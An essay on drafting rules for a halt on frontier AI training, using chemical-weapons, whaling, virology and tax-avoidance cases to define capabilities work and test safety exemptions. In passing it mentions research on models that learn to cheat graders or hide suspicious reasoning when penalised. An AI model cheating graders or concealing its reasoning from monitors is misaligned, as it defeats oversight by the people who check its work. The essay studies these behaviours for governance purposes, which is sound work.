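According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve future models. On the first day, an engineer could ask the new model to repair the billing system without breaking this rule, but asking it to repair a training script would break it, even though the two requests may look very similar in the logs.

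A purpose-based definition covers an activity because of what it is for, so it can still apply when methods change. A list of restricted training methods written in 2022 would probably have left out the reinforcement learning that turned GPT-4o into o1, but "work to make models more capable" would have covered it. The weakness is that nobody can measure a purpose, so someone has to infer it, and the people who know most about a project usually want it to go ahead.

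### Intent, design and effect

Suppose a team wants to train the laboratory's strongest model on 10,000 programming tasks during the halt. The team tells the board that it is studying whether models learn to cheat their graders.

The board could rely on the team's declared intent. This would take almost no work, but it would let every team exempt itself. The board could instead use a motive test, as tax law does, to look for the real reason behind the stated one, but a team of sixty people may have many reasons.

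The board could instead look for an objective purpose, meaning the purpose shown by the project's design. A study of cheating needs tasks on which the model can cheat and the researchers can catch it, a comparison group, and a point at which the team has enough data to stop. If 9,800 of the tasks offer no way to cheat, the project mainly trains the model to program, with a small study attached. The board can check this in the plan and the logs, so it does not have to guess what anyone was thinking.

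A test of foreseeable effect classifies an activity by what a competent engineer would expect it to do, regardless of its purpose. Training a model on 10,000 programming tasks will probably make it a better programmer, whatever the team hopes to learn. This is the hardest test to evade, but it also covers much honest safety work.

These tests suit different tasks, so a drafter can write the prohibition in terms of effect and the exemption in terms of objective purpose. The declared intent is still useful because the board can compare the design with it.

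### The general purpose criterion

The best model clause is the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. It treats all toxic chemicals, and the ingredients for making them, as chemical weapons unless someone intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, or law enforcement. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A simple list of banned poisons would not have worked, because industry uses many of them and chemists keep inventing more.

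The criterion already covered the Novichok nerve agents when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, although the member states didn't add the family to the convention's lists until 2019. Chlorine has never been on the lists, because waterworks and factories need it, but filling a bomb with it still violates the convention.

The quantity condition lets an inspector test a claim about purpose by arithmetic. A waterworks that treats 50 million litres a day with 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre uses 100 kilograms a day. A stock of 10 tonnes would last 100 days, which is a prudent reserve. A stock of 1,000 tonnes would last 27 years, which would be very hard to justify for water treatment. Without the condition, the inspector would have to prove what the manager intended to do with the chlorine.

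The condition on types works similarly. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of powerful opioids, and more than 120 hostages died. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, and the members argued for years about whether it covered such agents. In 2021 they decided that using them as aerosols was inconsistent with law enforcement. An exemption can therefore stay in dispute for a long time if drafters name a purpose without describing what serves it.

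For the most dangerous listed chemicals, the convention also limits each country to one tonne, whatever the purpose. The purpose criterion has not prevented every attack. International investigators concluded that Syria's air force had dropped chlorine on Syrian towns. The criterion made these attacks unlawful, but there was little warning of them because inspectors do not routinely check chlorine stocks.

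A similar clause for a halt might read: "Capabilities work means all training of models and all generation of training data, except for a permitted purpose, as long as the type and amount of computing are consistent with that purpose." The rule would also need a short list of permitted purposes. A team that claimed to be adapting a model to read hospital notes could then be asked to explain why it needed 10^26 FLOP when similar projects had used 10^23.

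### Whaling in the Antarctic

The International Court of Justice examined a research exemption in unusual detail in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, but Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets each government grant permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it thinks fit. The convention also allows whalers to process and sell the meat from these whales.

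Japan first objected to the moratorium, so it was not bound by it, but withdrew the objection in 1986. The next season it began a research programme called JARPA, which killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales over 18 years. In November 2005 it launched a successor, JARPA II, before the commission's scientists had finished reviewing the first. The new plan roughly doubled the yearly sample of minke whales and added two larger species.

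| Species | Planned catch per year | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, give or take 10% | 853 in 2005–06, about 450 in several later seasons, 170 in 2010–11, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50 | 18 in total over the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50 | None |

By the time of the case, the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, and neither concerned the programme's stated objectives.

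Australia sued Japan in 2010 and asked the court to define scientific research by four criteria, including peer review and a ban on lethal methods wherever non-lethal ones would work. The court declined, finding that the criteria described good research but did not establish what the treaty's words meant. It also refused to let Japan decide, because whether a hunt is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

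The judges split the phrase "for purposes of scientific research" in two. They asked whether the programme involved research, and then whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its own stated objectives. The elements they considered included:

- the decision to use lethal methods, and on what scale
- how the researchers chose the sample sizes
- how the actual catch compared with the target
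- the time frame
- the scientific output
- cooperation with related research projects

JARPA II passed the first part of the test, since the court accepted that its activities could broadly count as research, but it failed the second. Japan had not studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. The planned samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to answer the plan's own questions, and the process for setting the minke sample size was opaque. The programme also had no end date.

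The shortfall in the catch badly damaged Japan's case. Protest ships had disrupted several hunts, so the low numbers were not in themselves suspicious. But Japan maintained that it could still get meaningful results from far fewer whales, and it never revised its targets. The court inferred that the targets were larger than the research needed.

The International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to four that Japan's whaling permits were not for purposes of scientific research, and it ordered Japan to revoke them. UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014) summarised the finding as one of political and logistical considerations "rather than scientific research". The court's reasoning was narrower and is more useful to a drafter. The judges did not have to find that Japan was lying. They said that neither an official's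 other motives nor meat sales alone would disqualify a programme, but that such motives could not justify killing more whales than the research required.

Two smaller rulings also matter for drafting. By thirteen votes to three, the court found that Japan had met its procedural duties by submitting its plan for scientific review in the required form. The court still ruled against the programme, which it assessed against the objectives stated in that plan. The court also read the moratorium as covering all whaling outside the exemptions, although two of the three provisions in dispute mention only "commercial" whaling. Otherwise, no rule would have applied to a hunt that was neither research nor commerce. A halt should close the same gap by forbidding all covered training that does not qualify for an exemption.

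### What Japan did next

Japan said it would comply. Payne (2014), in *Australia v. Japan*, pointed out at the time that the judgment left Japan plenty of room to continue whaling, because it did not affect the hunt in the North Pacific or rule out future whaling that met the convention's requirements.

Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. It then drew up a new 12-year research plan to take 333 minke whales a year, about 39% of the old target. An expert panel appointed by the whaling commission was not persuaded that the research required killing whales, but Japan took 333 in each of the next four seasons anyway. In October 2015 it also stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about living resources of the sea, so Australia could not easily sue again. In 2019 it left the whaling commission, ended the Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in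 its own waters.

The reasonableness test therefore reduced the catch to less than half of what was planned, though the new catch was still higher than in some of the disrupted seasons. The test could not stop a government that was willing to resize the programme, avoid the court and eventually leave. A joint laboratory's charter can make accepting the reviewer's jurisdiction a condition of membership, but preventing a member from leaving is much harder.

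### Two pauses in virology

Gain-of-function research, in the disputed sense, means experiments that make a virus or other disease agent more dangerous, often to learn how it might evolve. The United States has twice paused federal funding for it, and both times scientists disagreed about what the pause covered.

The October 2014 pause applied to influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It used a test of foreseeable effect, stopping new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make these viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Researchers could still study natural strains unless they expected the tests to have that result. An agency head could also exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

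The pause halted 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers had wanted to adapt the virus to mice to test vaccines and drugs. The definition covered this work despite its medical purpose because mice are mammals.

A harder dispute concerned EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology on bat coronaviruses. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the pause covered EcoHealth's plan to combine parts of different viruses. The group argued that it did not, partly because nobody had shown that the parent virus infected people. The staff agreed, on condition that the researchers stop and report if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. NIH told Congress in 2021 that mice infected with one of the combined viruses had become sicker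 than mice infected with the parent, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth said it had reported the result in 2018. NIH also said that the viruses were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have been its source.

To judge the expected effect, the funder relied heavily on the applicant's forecast. The condition about growth was a sensible safeguard because it replaced that forecast with a measurement once the work began, but the researchers measured and reported the growth themselves. For an AI project, outside evaluators could run the equivalent test after each checkpoint.

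The government lifted the first pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review, which did not cover disease surveillance or vaccine production. Only a handful of projects went through that review in the following years.

An executive order imposed the second pause in May 2025. It covers work on any infectious agent or toxin if the work could have "significant societal consequences" and would "seek or achieve" any of seven outcomes, such as evading immunity or resisting treatment. The order ended funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Elsewhere it suspended funding until officials wrote a new policy, which was due within 120 days. NIH told researchers to identify their own affected projects by the end of June, and that summer it flagged more than 40, including some on tuberculosis. Officials missed the September deadline for the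 new policy.

The words "seek or achieve" cover both purpose and effect, so they apply to a researcher who makes a dangerous strain by accident and to one who tries to make one and fails. But nobody knows what an experiment will achieve until it is over, so a cautious laboratory will avoid any work that might be covered, which is hard for scientists who study drug resistance. A drafter who borrows the phrase for a halt should provide a quick way to find out whether a project is covered, and should put an end date on the suspension in case the detailed policy is late. Both pauses also worked through federal grants, so neither bound privately funded laboratories.

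### What counts as capabilities work

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for rules that limit how much compute companies use to improve AI. They want restricting the defined activities to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies adjust or reframe their work to escape the restriction. They also want reasonable experts to agree on how the definition classifies a project, even when they disagree about how much the project contributes to progress.

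Counting everything an AI company does would meet all these aims, but they reject that option because companies should be able to use their remaining compute on safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. Their definition therefore excludes several kinds of work from the capabilities total, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If those two prove too hard to judge, they would accept counting one or both.

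They openly prefer including too much to including too little, because they consider it much worse to miss work that speeds up AI than to count work that doesn't. They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, which avoids disputes over each small job.

That preference for over-inclusion suits a cap better than a halt. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips, may use 15% of them for capabilities work, and has a safety project on 5,000 chips that might also improve its models. If the auditor counts the project as capabilities work, it can still go ahead, and 10,000 chips remain for other capabilities work. Under a halt that forbids capabilities work, the same classification ends the project. An exemption that teams can apply for is therefore necessary under an over-inclusive halt but not under an over-inclusive cap.

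Larsen and Dean would also count mixed work, and they think the exact boundary matters little so long as nobody can use the exempt compute to greatly improve capabilities. An activity's purpose can also change afterwards. Serving customers is not capabilities work, but a company can train on the resulting conversations, so Larsen and Dean's compute disclosures mark the part of customer service that feeds back into training. In their example, that part uses 2% of all compute.

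They warn that projects can be misclassified without any intent to deceive. As one safeguard, each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a mislabeled project takes 10% of that compute, its chance of being chosen at least once in 30 independent draws is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. For a project that takes 1%, the chance is about 26%. With disclosures every two weeks, as they suggest, even the smaller project would almost certainly appear within a year, though someone would still have to read the description and recognise the problem.

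Other proposals try to avoid defining capabilities work so broadly. The think tank IFP would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and push companies to move resources out of them once they cross a threshold. This spares more harmless work, but it depends on identifying the dangerous activities correctly in advance. The proposal by Lifland and colleagues includes a temporary pause during which all compute must go to inference (running finished models). An auditor can check this without asking anyone's purpose. However, engineers also run finished models to generate training data, so the rule would have to allow inference only for outside customers. The pause would also stop safety research that involves training.

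### Safety work that makes models more able

Much safety research also makes AI systems more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models follow their users' intentions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The technique made models safer in some respects and was a large commercial advance. During a halt, a strict effect test would have prohibited work on it.

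Anthropic's six-week delay raises the same difficulty. The announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), gives better security for the model's weights and better alignment as the two main reasons. A commenter on the post adds that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Those researchers will bring their old methods, and a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a more useful product. None of this suggests bad faith, but it makes a team's name poor evidence of what its work is for.

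Amodei would allow narrow exceptions for safety and security work. The security exception is easier to define, because strengthening access controls and guarding data centres better seldom require training a model. For the safety exception, limits on what a team may do and keep are more reliable than a list of permitted topics, such as detecting deception, because a team can link almost any training run to a topic.

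An exception that is too narrow also does harm. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. Because the starting figures are assumptions, the size of the fall is only illustrative. In the same model, fixing the share for safety before anyone knows which methods will work loses little, unless safety work also advances capability. A board could therefore approve purely protective work for the whole halt, but should review projects that also advance capability as their results come in.

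### A test for the safety exemption

Drafters can apply the whaling court's questions to a halt with few changes. A sample clause might read: "During a halt, a team may carry out covered training for safety research if the outside evaluators find the training's design and conduct reasonable for answering the question in the team's registered plan. Nobody may use the resulting weights for any other purpose."

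The second sentence avoids a flaw in the whaling rules, which let Japan sell the meat from whales killed under research permits. Trained weights are worth far more to an AI laboratory than whale meat was to the whalers. Requiring the team to delete them removes most of the reason to use the research exemption to get a better model. The evaluators could keep a sealed copy to check the results.

Two hypothetical projects both need to further train the laboratory's old model, which took more than 10^27 FLOP to train. Each would use more than the 10^25 FLOP that the halt allows for repairs to that model.

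The first team studies whether penalising a model for suspicious reasoning teaches it to hide that reasoning. It will compare runs with and without the penalty. In past work, how often the model hid its reasoning varied across identical runs with a standard deviation σ of 6 percentage points, and the team wants to detect a difference δ of 6 points. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size is 16(σ/δ)² runs in each group. That gives 16 per group, or 32 in all. Each run takes 10^24 FLOP, so the project needs 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

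The other team says it is studying whether longer training makes models less honest. It plans one run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, although its pilot showed the effect by 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

| What the evaluators check | Hidden-reasoning study | "Honesty" run |
|---|---|---|
| Planned compute | 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Compute the question needs | 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP | About 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Smaller models | Tried, but they rarely hid their reasoning | Not tried |
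| Training tasks that bear on the question | 90% | 2%; the rest teach programming |
| Comparison group | 16 runs | None |
| Work done against the plan | 31 of 32 runs | 3 of 20 honesty tests |
| Publication | Full results within six months | A summary, with no date |
| Resulting weights | Deleted after the evaluators' check | Passed to the internal coding team |

The honesty run involves some real research, as JARPA II did, so asking whether it is "research" would not settle whether it should be exempt. It does not qualify because it is sixty times larger than its question requires and almost all of its tasks serve another end. Without accusing anyone of lying, the evaluators can offer to approve the study at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which fits within the repair allowance. If the team then loses interest, the board can reasonably suspect that it wanted the larger run for something other than the study.

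No single row should decide a case. For example, some safety results are too dangerous to publish, and a team could give them to the evaluators in confidence instead. A project may also fall behind its plan because hardware broke. An honest team would then revise the plan, which Japan did not do.

Like the court, the evaluators should also not judge whether a project's question is important. Otherwise, states that want a stricter halt could reject every project as not valuable enough, and states that want speed could call every training run vital to safety. The two sides would have less to argue about if the evaluators compared each project with its own stated question.

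A determined team could still split the large run into a series of studies, each a reasonable size for its own question, much as Japan returned with a smaller hunt. The halt therefore needs a ceiling on total exempt training, like the one-tonne limit for the worst chemicals. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would leave room for three projects the size of the hidden-reasoning study. The evaluators would have to turn down a fourth good proposal or ask the board to raise the ceiling.

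## Substance-over-form tests from tax law

Evaluators who suspect that a series of safety studies is one large training run have to look past the team's description. For about ninety years, tax courts have done this with substance-over-form tests, which classify an arrangement by what it does and not by what its parties call it. Several of these tests would also work in a halt on AI systems, but courts weigh them against a strong opposing principle.

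### The right to pay less tax

In Britain in the early 1930s, a rich person could deduct promised annual payments from income subject to surtax, but not servants' wages. The Duke of Westminster therefore signed deeds promising his gardener and other staff weekly sums for up to seven years, officially in recognition of past service. A covering letter told them he expected them to treat the money as part of their usual pay.

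In *Inland Revenue Commissioners v. Duke of Westminster* (1936), the tax authority argued that the Duke's payments to his staff under deeds were wages, but the House of Lords ruled for the Duke by four to one. The deeds gave the staff real legal rights, since a gardener who left the Duke's service could still collect the money. Lord Tomlin wrote that everyone is entitled to arrange their affairs so as to owe less tax, if they can.

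The same principle protects a team that plans a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP because the halt sets the limit at 10^27. If wanting to stay under the limit were evidence of evasion, developers could not safely rely on the limit when planning runs.

### Mrs Gregory's six-day company

Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in a company called Monitor. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If United had simply handed them to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend. In September 1928 she took a longer route:

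- On 18 September she formed a new company, Averill.
- On 21 September United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to her.
- On 24 September Averill dissolved and gave her the Monitor shares, which she immediately sold for $133,333.33.

The tax code let shareholders receive shares tax-free in a corporate reorganisation. The definition of a reorganisation included any transfer of assets from one corporation to another if the first corporation or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. Gregory, United's only shareholder, controlled Averill, so United's transfer of assets to Averill met the definition. She reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, the sale price less an apportioned cost of $57,325.45. The tax authority ignored Averill and treated the whole sale price as a dividend.

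In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court agreed with the tax authority. It accepted that taxpayers may lawfully reduce their taxes, and asked whether what Gregory had done, apart from her motive, "was the thing which the statute intended". The Court read the relief as covering transfers made under a plan to reorganise a business, and Averill never had any business.

IRC v Duke of Westminster and Gregory v Helvering conflict less than they seem to. The Duke's deeds created obligations that lasted for years, while Averill, the company in Gregory, existed for six days and only passed the shares along. The American judges could also say what the reorganisation rules were for. The text of a halt should therefore state its purpose, so that evaluators don't have to guess it.

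### When several steps count as one

American courts developed Gregory's case into the step-transaction doctrine, under which they treat formally separate steps as one transaction. They use three tests:

- **Binding commitment:** when the parties took the first step, they had a legal duty to take the later ones.
- **Mutual interdependence:** the steps would have been pointless without one another.
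- **End result:** the parties intended from the start to take all the steps in order to reach a particular result.

The choice of test decided *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois v. Commissioner* (1982). McDonald's took over a group of franchised restaurants by merger in 1973, paying the owners in its own shares. The owners wanted cash and sold nearly all the shares about six months later. If the merger and the sale were separate transactions, McDonald's had acquired the restaurants in a tax-free reorganisation and had to keep the owners' old, lower cost figures. If they were one transaction, McDonald's had bought the restaurants and could claim larger deductions.

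The owners had no duty to sell, so the binding-commitment test would have treated the steps separately, as the Tax Court had done. The appeals court combined them under the other two tests because the owners had always meant to sell their shares and would not have agreed to the merger without terms that made selling easy.

In this case it was the taxpayer who asked the court to combine the steps. Similarly, the cautious camp in the invented laboratory might want to combine several small projects so that together they exceed the limit.

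Timing alone does not settle such cases. In *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), other McDonald's franchisees also sold most of their shares within a year of a merger. The Tax Court treated the merger and the sale as separate transactions because it found that the franchisees had originally meant to keep the shares.

### The British approach and its limits

British courts moved away from the Duke's case without overruling it. In *W.T. Ramsay Ltd v. Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1981), a farming company had made a large taxable gain and bought a ready-made scheme to create a matching loss. It made two equal loans at 11% interest, then used an option in their terms to cut one rate to zero and raise the other to 22%. This made the second loan more valuable, and the planners had arranged for the profit on it to be exempt from tax and for an equal loss elsewhere to be deductible. The money went round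 in a circle, and apart from fees the company was no worse off. The House of Lords looked at the scheme as a whole and found no real loss.

In *Barclays Mercantile v. Mawson* (2004), the House of Lords explained *Ramsay* as ordinary statutory interpretation, although lawyers had for some years treated it as a special rule against tax schemes. A court reads the statute in light of its purpose to work out what it is meant to cover, then decides whether the facts, viewed realistically, fall within it.

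This approach has limits. In *Craven v. White* (1988), the owners of a company moved its shares offshore while still negotiating a sale. The Lords refused to combine the two steps because the sale was too uncertain when the shares were moved. In *MacNiven v. Westmoreland* (2001), a pension scheme lent money to a company it owned so that the company could pay the overdue interest it owed the scheme. The Lords held that the company had "paid" the interest, even though the money came straight back to the lender. In *Barclays Mercantile* itself, the bank had bought a gas pipeline and leased it back to the seller. The bank won because the statute gave an allowance for the purchase no matter what the seller did with the money.

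*Westmoreland* shows the risk of using technical definitions in a prohibition. If the rules for a halt define a training run as "one continuous computation", a team that stops and restarts training has carried out two runs, and a British judge might feel bound to agree. The prohibition should use a broader phrase, such as "training that contributes to a model", and keep the narrow definition for the register.

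Tax planners soon tried to recreate the uncertainty that had saved the owners in *Craven*. In *Scottish Provident*, decided on the same day as *Barclays Mercantile*, they deliberately built in a small but real risk that the second step would fail. The Lords ignored the risk because it had no commercial purpose and the parties expected the plan to go through.

### Economic substance in American law

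American courts also developed the economic substance doctrine, which denies a tax benefit if the transaction lacks economic substance or a business purpose. Some courts required a transaction to have both a real economic effect and a purpose other than saving tax, some accepted either, and others weighed several factors.

In 2010, Congress adopted the strict version of the economic substance doctrine in section 7701(o) of the tax code. Where the doctrine "is relevant", a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it. Federal income tax savings do not count towards either condition. The term "transaction" includes a series of transactions.

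A taxpayer who fails the test owes a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the return did not adequately disclose the facts. *Tax Court Addresses Economic Substance and Disclosure Penalties in Micro-Captive Case* explains that the penalty applies regardless of the taxpayer's intent.

Judge Jones (2025) applied both conditions in the US Tax Court case *Patel v. Commissioner*. Sunil Patel, a Texas eye surgeon, set up two small insurance companies, and his businesses paid them just over $4.5 million in deductible premiums over four years. The businesses also bought ordinary insurance against many of the same risks, for $68,000 to $106,000 a year. Much of the money his insurers put into a shared reinsurance pool came back to them within a year, so his economic position barely changed. His assistant asked by email "what the max is that we can pay into the captive", which suggested that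 the premiums were based on the tax limit rather than the risks. The court upheld the 40% penalty rate.

### When may a court look past the form?

The main recent dispute is over the words "is relevant". In *Patel*, the Tax Court held that relevance is a separate question, which a court must answer before applying the two conditions. It found that courts had often applied the doctrine to insurance arrangements in earlier cases, so it went on to apply them.

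In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), the Tenth Circuit took a broader view. Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, had found a mismatch in the 2017 tax law that let some profits go untaxed if it sold a foreign subsidiary before the last day of the year. It exploited the mismatch over four days in December 2018 through a four-step plan called Project Soy. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of artificial earnings in a Belgian subsidiary. In the fourth, the group sold the subsidiary to its British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion, and the artificial earnings allowed it to deduct the whole gain.

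The company admitted that the first three steps did not meaningfully change its position and had no substantial purpose besides tax. It argued that the doctrine was still irrelevant because the steps were basic business transactions, such as forming a company. Two of the three judges disagreed. They assessed the project as a whole, because otherwise any company could protect a scheme by including a few ordinary steps. They held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the tax code mechanically to gain a benefit that Congress did not intend.

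Judge Eid, dissenting, thought this gave the government "a blank check". According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the dissent would use the doctrine only when the parties dispute whether the taxpayer has done, in economic terms, what a provision requires. Taxpayers would still be free to choose when to sell and which corporate form to use. Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* highlights the majority's focus on the integrated plan and notes that it declined to set out a clear framework for deciding when the doctrine is relevant. Federal Tax Procedure Blog's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) defends the majority, arguing that the 2010 law left the old doctrine in place and only added rules for applying it.

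The Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case in August 2026, with only three of its twelve active judges voting for a rehearing. In the order, *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026), Eid again argued for a separate relevance test based on past cases. The company's supporters also objected that strict penalties under an unclear doctrine deny people fair notice, an argument covered in Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* (2026).

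Another appeals court may soon have to take a position. EY's *IRS and pharmaceutical company file cross-appeals in case on economic substance doctrine* (2026) reports that a Michigan judge approved an $89.2 million refund to the drug company Perrigo in January 2026 and that both sides have appealed. Davis Polk notes that the judge did not consider the purpose condition demanding.

A new joint laboratory has no earlier cases to consult, so its evaluators could not start with the Tax Court's method. They could use the Tenth Circuit's method from the first day, provided the drafters state the halt's purpose. But that method needs a limit, because rule-makers sometimes intend the form to be decisive. In *Summa Holdings v. Commissioner* (2017), an appeals court refused to disregard the form of a type of export company that Congress had designed to have no real activity. The halt's allowance of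 10^25 FLOP for repairs to an old model is similar. If a team uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a genuine repair, the evaluators should not deny the allowance merely because the team planned the repair to fit within it.

### Four questions for an AI laboratory

Tax courts are mainly interested in whether someone's economic position changed. For an AI activity, evaluators can ask four questions instead:

- Did the activity change any weights that the laboratory kept?
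- Did a model become more capable, on tests that were not part of the activity?
- Who relies on the outputs, including answers, data and new weights?
- Would each step have been worth taking without the others?

In tax cases, inactivity is suspicious, as it was with Averill, but a disguised training run looks suspicious because it does a great deal. Only the label on the run, or the stop between its two halves, does nothing. Evaluators can therefore ask what would change if the questionable element were removed. Mrs Gregory would still have ended up with the Monitor shares without Averill, and a sliced run would have produced much the same weights if the team had not stopped and restarted it.

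AI rules can also borrow the American requirement to meet both conditions. A run should count as evaluation only if it produces a measurement that somebody needs and does not give the laboratory a better model to use. A team that keeps an improved model should fail this test even if its measurement was real, just as Patel's scheme would have failed if he had shown only that he wanted some insurance.

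### A run called "evaluation"

During the halt, a team runs reinforcement learning on the laboratory's strongest old model and logs the job as "evaluation". The job scores the model's attempts at 50,000 programming tasks and also updates its weights. The team keeps the final checkpoint, which scores 146 on an independent capability index, compared with 140 for the original model. A month later, the coding group builds a new assistant from the checkpoint.

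The weights changed, the model improved, and the coding group relies on the result, so the job was training. The team did measure something, but it could have obtained the scores without updating the weights.

Other jobs with the same label are harder to classify.

| What the team does | Weights kept? | Who relies on the outputs | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on 50,000 tasks and keeps only the scores | Unchanged | Evaluators | Evaluation |
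| Trains a copy to reveal hidden abilities, then deletes it | No | Evaluators | Evaluation, if the team registered the copy |
| Updates the weights after each batch and keeps them | Yes | The coding group | Training |
| Runs the model without changing it, then trains on its best answers next month | Unchanged at first, then yes | Next month's training run | Production of training data, counted with that run |

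The job with the deleted copy shows why a change in weights is not a sufficient criterion on its own. Evaluators sometimes have to train a model briefly to reveal a dangerous ability that it may not show when simply asked. Some systems also adjust their weights temporarily while working on a problem, so even a genuine test changes them. Whether anyone keeps the changed weights is a better guide, and an auditor can check this by comparing the model's hash before the test with the hash of the model in use afterwards.

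Each step in the last row looks ordinary on its own, because the evaluation changed no weights and next month's run may be small enough to fit the repair allowance. To judge the steps together, the evaluators would have to ask why the team saved the answers. If the team kept complete, graded solutions in the format its training program needs, the evaluation was probably the first stage of the training. The link is much weaker if the team kept a few examples to explain the scores and somebody later found another use for them. The later run would still count as training, but the evaluators would have no reason to accuse the team of hiding it.

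### Three national teams

Suppose that national laboratories in three member states each train a model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP during the halt. One model specialises in programming, one in mathematics and one in biology. Soon after the last run ends, the joint laboratory combines the three models into one. This is technically realistic, as researchers at Meta described a method in 2024 for training copies of a model separately on different subjects, merging them and briefly training the result so that it learned which part to use.

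The lineage total puts the combined model over the 10^27 FLOP limit, because its ancestors took 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, but by then the training is over. If the evaluators can show earlier that the three runs are one project, they can stop it when the combined total reaches the limit. If two teams have finished by then, the third could use only 2 × 10^26 FLOP, half of what it planned.

Whether they can show this depends on which step-transaction test the rule adopts.

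| Test | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | No agreement obliges any state to hand over its model | Three runs |
| Mutual interdependence | Each team left out subjects assigned to the others, so its model is of little use alone | One run |
| End result | A design document from before the first run describes the combined model | One run |

The binding commitment test gives the clearest answer in advance, but it is a poor test for a halt because teams can avoid it by never signing anything. The end result test covers more cases, but it works only if someone finds the plan. The mutual interdependence test suits evaluators best, because engineers can examine the models and data even if nobody admits to a plan. Complementary gaps in the training data are stronger evidence of interdependence than matching designs, which are weak evidence because unrelated teams often copy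 the same published design.

The states might agree to put the merger to a later vote that could fail. If they are really undecided, as the owners in *Craven* were, the evaluators should treat the runs as separate until the states decide to merge them. If the vote is a formality that the states added to create doubt, the evaluators should ignore it, as the Lords did in *Scottish Provident*. A state that has already reserved computers for the merger will find it hard to argue that it was undecided.

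The interdependence test also works if the states keep the three models separate and build a system to route requests between them, because each model was still of little use until the others existed. The lineage formula does not cover this arrangement.

A sample clause might read: "The evaluators shall count training runs as one run if each would have served little purpose without the others, or if the teams planned from the start to combine the results in a particular model or system." The word "particular" is there to prevent overreach by the cautious camp. Nearly everything an AI laboratory does is meant to lead to better AI, so if that counted as the end result, the evaluators would have to combine all of the laboratory's projects. A hospital model that has been in use for a year should not become part of a forbidden run because someone later finds a way to merge it with two others,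 though the lineage total would still apply to the merged model.

The clause should apply no matter which body carries out the run. In *Rossendale v. Hurstwood* (2021), landlords had leased empty buildings to shell companies so that the shells would owe the local property tax. The UK Supreme Court read the tax as falling on whoever had the practical ability to bring a building back into use. Similarly, if a contractor signs for a run but a national laboratory chooses the data and takes the weights, the evaluators should treat it as the laboratory's run.

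### Where the comparison breaks down

A tax court can measure a taxpayer's gain by calculating the tax with and without the arrangement. A team that avoids a halt gains a better or earlier model, and experts may disagree widely about how much that matters. Evaluators will therefore have less evidence that the team had a reason to disguise its work, and should rely more on what the run physically did.

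Tax judges also have a long line of cases to follow and the power to demand documents. A joint laboratory's evaluators would have no past cases to follow, and only the powers the member states gave them. They could not examine the three national teams' data if the charter covered only the joint laboratory's own computers. Publishing the reasons for each decision would slowly build a body of cases, though the first few teams would have to act with little guidance.

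Time is the largest difference. The Supreme Court decided Mrs Gregory's case more than six years after she sold her shares, and the Tenth Circuit ruled on Project Soy more than seven years after the group completed it. These delays did limited harm, because a court can order someone to repay money with interest. Liberty Global had already paid the disputed tax and was suing to get about $110 million back. A developer can delete a trained model's weights, but by then people may already have copied them, trained another model on the first one's answers or learned how to repeat the work.

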